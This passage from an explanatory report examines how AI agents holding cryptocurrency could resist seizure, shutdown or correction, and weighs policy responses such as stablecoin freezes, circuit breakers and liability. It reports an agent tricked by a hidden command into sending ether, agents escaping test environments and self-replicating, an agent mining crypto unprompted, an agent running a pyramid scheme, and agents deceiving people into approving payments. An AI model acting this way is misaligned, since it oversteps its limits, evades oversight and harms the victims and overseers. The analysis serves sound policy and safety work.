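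In an informal poll weighted by holdings, about 87 percent of the vote was in favor, but holders of only about 5 percent of all ether took part. On July 20 most miners switched to the new version, and members could get their money back.

Some people refused and kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic. They argued that a blockchain is little better than a bank if its users can reverse a valid payment. Anyone who held ether before the split had the same number of coins on both blockchains afterward. The hacker kept 3.6 million coins on Ethereum Classic, but they were worth far less than the ether had been.

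Ethereum's users could in principle take an AI's ether the same way, without its key, but they would find it much harder to agree on this today. The money stolen in 2016 was stuck in one place, whereas a thief can now scatter ether within hours. The 2016 theft also involved over 4 percent of all ether, while the 420,000 ether that the Binance hackers still held is about 0.35 percent.

A split would also do more damage now, because many exchanges, lenders and stablecoins rely on Ethereum's records. After a split, every USDC on Ethereum would exist on both blockchains, but Circle would have only one dollar for each pair and would have to choose which to honor. Users have already rejected a more sympathetic case. In November 2017 somebody accidentally disabled a contract that many multisig wallets depended on, locking up about 514,000 ether. A proposal to restore the money failed, although it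 would not have taken money from anyone else.

An AI's protection from other Ethereum users weakens as its share of all ether grows, because more people would have something to gain from a fork. Nobody would split Ethereum over an AI with $400,000, but users might do so over a fund with 14 percent of all ether.

### Courts and police

A judge can order Circle, an exchange or a host to act, but an order against a wallet has no effect unless somebody can sign its transactions. Police therefore look for private keys. In 2022 US agents recovered about 94,000 bitcoin stolen in 2016 after decrypting a file of keys in a suspect's online storage. If a key exists only inside an enclave, no suspect has such a file. Police could seize the server and stop the AI, but they could take the money only by breaking the enclave.

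They can also trace the people behind an anonymous service. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran Bitcoin Fog, which hid who had paid whom. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the court found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough.

When no one can shut down a program, prosecutors can still charge its developers if they are within reach, as they did with Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash. Storm stood trial in New York in 2025 on charges of conspiring to launder money, run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, and violate sanctions. Prosecutors accused him of knowingly helping criminals hide more than $1 billion. In August the jury convicted him on the licensing charge but could not agree on the other two. Prosecutors asked to schedule a retrial on those two charges for early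 October 2026, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*.

Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him on all three charges. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that she heard both sides in April 2026 but did not rule that day. As of that hearing, he was free on $2 million bail, his conviction still stood, and there was no new verdict on the other charges.

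Storm's lawyers argued that maintaining a lawful tool for ordinary people doesn't make him an accomplice of the criminals who also use it, and that the case would criminalize publishing software. Prosecutors replied that his work had helped money launderers and that he had profited from it. One prosecutor implied that anybody whose coins had mixed with criminals' coins in the pools might be liable too, which caused a stir in the courtroom.

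Allen and colleagues observe that the case depends on the work of running the service rather than on writing unchangeable contracts. Somebody who releases an AI with its own wallet and then leaves it alone might therefore be harder to convict than somebody who keeps maintaining it. A conviction could discourage the next builder, but it wouldn't stop the pools, which are still running, or any other capital already deployed.

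Prosecutors have had less success against people who took money by using a system in ways its designers hadn't intended. Brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno exploited a flaw in software used with Ethereum to take about $25 million from trading bots. Their wire fraud trial ended with a hung jury, and on November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them because the government had not proved they made a materially false statement. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) notes that she relied on a 2025 decision that set aside the wire fraud conviction of Avraham Eisenberg, who had taken more than $100 million from the trading service Mango Markets.

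Both decisions concern one statute, and other laws may still apply. The decisions could help or hurt an AI's fund. Someone whose AI makes money from flaws in other people's contracts may not be guilty of wire fraud, but the same may be true of someone who empties the AI's wallet through a flaw in the AI's contract.

### Thieves

Thieves can take cryptocurrency without a court order or an issuer's cooperation. According to TRM Labs figures in The Korea Times, they took $2.9 billion in nearly 150 attacks in 2025, or about $19 million per attack. That was roughly 0.1 percent of all cryptocurrency, so the average holder's risk was far below the 5 percent a year in the earlier example.

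An AI that trades or pays bills all day needs an online wallet, which makes it more exposed to theft than the average holder, who may leave coins untouched for years. The Binance hackers used a compromised laptop and manipulated the system that approves transactions from such a wallet. The AI itself can also be tricked. Marino and Juels describe how an attacker sent a hidden command to AIxbt, a popular agent, and got it to transfer $100,000 of ether. Somebody can also take a DAO's treasury by buying votes.

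Binance set aside $6.34 billion of its own money to cover the loss. An ownerless fund has no parent company to do that, so it permanently loses whatever stablecoins a thief converts before the issuer freezes them, and any stolen ether, which no issuer can freeze.

### "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents"

Allen and colleagues take seriously the possibility that some AI agents could not be shut down. In a 2026 survey, they call these "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" and say they may also have crypto wallets and social media accounts. Somebody could release one deliberately, or an agent built for ordinary work could escape from its test environment and copy itself.

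They report that some of the necessary abilities already exist. The length of tasks that leading agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and there are signs that the pace is increasing. In tests, existing models have also created a separate working copy of themselves on the same machine.

In research from 2025, AI models could not yet copy themselves onto outside computers. They succeeded at many of the separate steps but could not complete the whole process, and they had particular trouble with identity checks. Models have improved since, so they can probably do more now than those results show. Companies set up these identity checks and can make them stricter or drop them.

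Marino and Juels say that crypto creates three new ways for AI to cause harm. Agents could make payments that nobody can stop or reverse, hide behind addresses that nobody can link to them, and hire strangers through contracts that pay automatically. The strangers wouldn't have to trust the agent or even know that it was an AI.

In their main example, a person tells an agent to increase its holdings however it likes, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract would keep attracting victims after somebody shut down the agent. Stopping an AI's capital is therefore a separate task from shutting down the AI, and it can be harder.

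An agent can start acquiring cryptocurrency even if nobody gives it a wallet. Marino and Juels cite a case in which researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had started to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. They argue that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, like the ability to write malicious software.

The two papers aren't independent, because Juels is an author of both. Neither includes an example of an agent that people have tried and failed to shut down. Marino and Juels also accept that the technology has gaps that would make the harms milder, including stablecoin freezes, identity checks at exchanges and the possibility of another fork. But people have to find the agent before they can use any of these measures, and Allen and colleagues leave open how anyone would reliably do that when no single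 party runs the infrastructure.

### A named person for every agent

One proposal is that every agent with a wallet should have a person who answers for it. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes a technical version, in which a smart contract holds the money and checks the agent's credentials and the purpose of the payment before releasing it. A shop could then refuse agents without credentials, and a customer who lost money would know whom to sue.

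A developer who wants an agent to have no owner won't name one on the registration form, or will pay a stranger $500 to sign it. The rule would mostly affect people who obey it, such as a student with $50 in an experimental agent, who would have to give their identity to a registry that hackers could steal from. Even a registered owner may have no money to pay compensation.

### Duties attached to the assets

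Issuers can build controls into the assets instead. The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of July 2025, requires issuers to be able to freeze, seize or destroy their tokens when lawfully ordered to. It takes effect by January 2027. These controls have a large advantage over registration because Circle can freeze an AI's USDC without finding out who built the AI.

Freezes can harm lawful users. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) reports that not all of the frozen wallets belonged to hackers. A shop that unknowingly accepts stolen tokens could lose access to its money while it tries to prove its case. Tether's lawyers have discussed fees of up to 20 percent for reissuing tokens in some cases, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Coin-Turk's *Tether, dondurulan USDT'lerin 1,28 milyar dolarını yeniden ihraç etti*. At that rate, a shop with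 a valid claim to $10,000 would get $8,000 back. The analytics firm BitOK found that people had sent $65.7 million of USDT to 463 wallets that Tether had already blocked. Tether later destroyed those tokens.

Ether and bitcoin also have no issuer who could carry out the duty. Stricter rules for stablecoins could push the agents that regulators worry about most toward assets that nobody can freeze.

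Developers can add limits of their own. Allen and colleagues suggest spending caps and "circuit breakers", which suspend an agent when it behaves unusually. A breaker could stop an agent that normally spends $200 a day from spending $20,000 in an hour. Marino and Juels suggest kill switches for contracts that agents create. These limits would help with accidents like Lobstar Wilde's, but a developer who wants an unstoppable agent can leave them out.

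### Checks on payments and hosting

Exchanges, wallet companies and hosts could look for signs that an AI is acting without a person. Marino and Juels suggest that platforms require proof, such as a fingerprint or face scan on a phone, that a person has approved an unusual transaction. They also warn that an agent might deceive someone into giving that approval.

The bigger difficulty is that harmful agents are rare. Suppose 100 out of every million payments come from harmful agents. A test that catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the other payments would stop 99 harmful payments and 9,999 lawful ones. Only about one in a hundred flagged payments would be harmful, and staff who see so many false alarms may start approving everything.

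Identity checks at hosting companies would be more useful than checks at exchanges against an AI trying to keep itself running, because it needs a computer constantly but may need an exchange only once a year. Models also struggled with identity checks in the replication tests. But checks at hosting companies would burden customers with good reasons to rent servers anonymously, such as journalists in repressive countries, and would not affect hosts in places that don't require them.

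### Liability for whoever deploys the agent

Lawmakers can also hold the developer or user liable for what an agent does. A California law that took effect on January 1, 2026 prevents people who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in court, as a defense, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. New European Union product liability rules, which treat software as a product, apply to products sold from December 9, 2026. Neither law is specifically about wallets, and no government appears to have adopted a rule in 2026 written for AI agents that hold crypto.

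Liability gives developers a reason to set spending limits before they release an agent and to keep a kill switch, without requiring anyone to watch every payment. It could also discourage people from publishing useful software, because they can't predict how strangers will use it. The European rules exempt free, open-source software supplied outside a business, which protects hobbyists but could also cover someone who publishes the code for an ownerless agent.

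If the AI's developer is anonymous, bankrupt or dead, a victim who wins $1 million in court could collect it from the AI's wallet only with help from somebody who has the key or from an issuer that can freeze and reissue the tokens.
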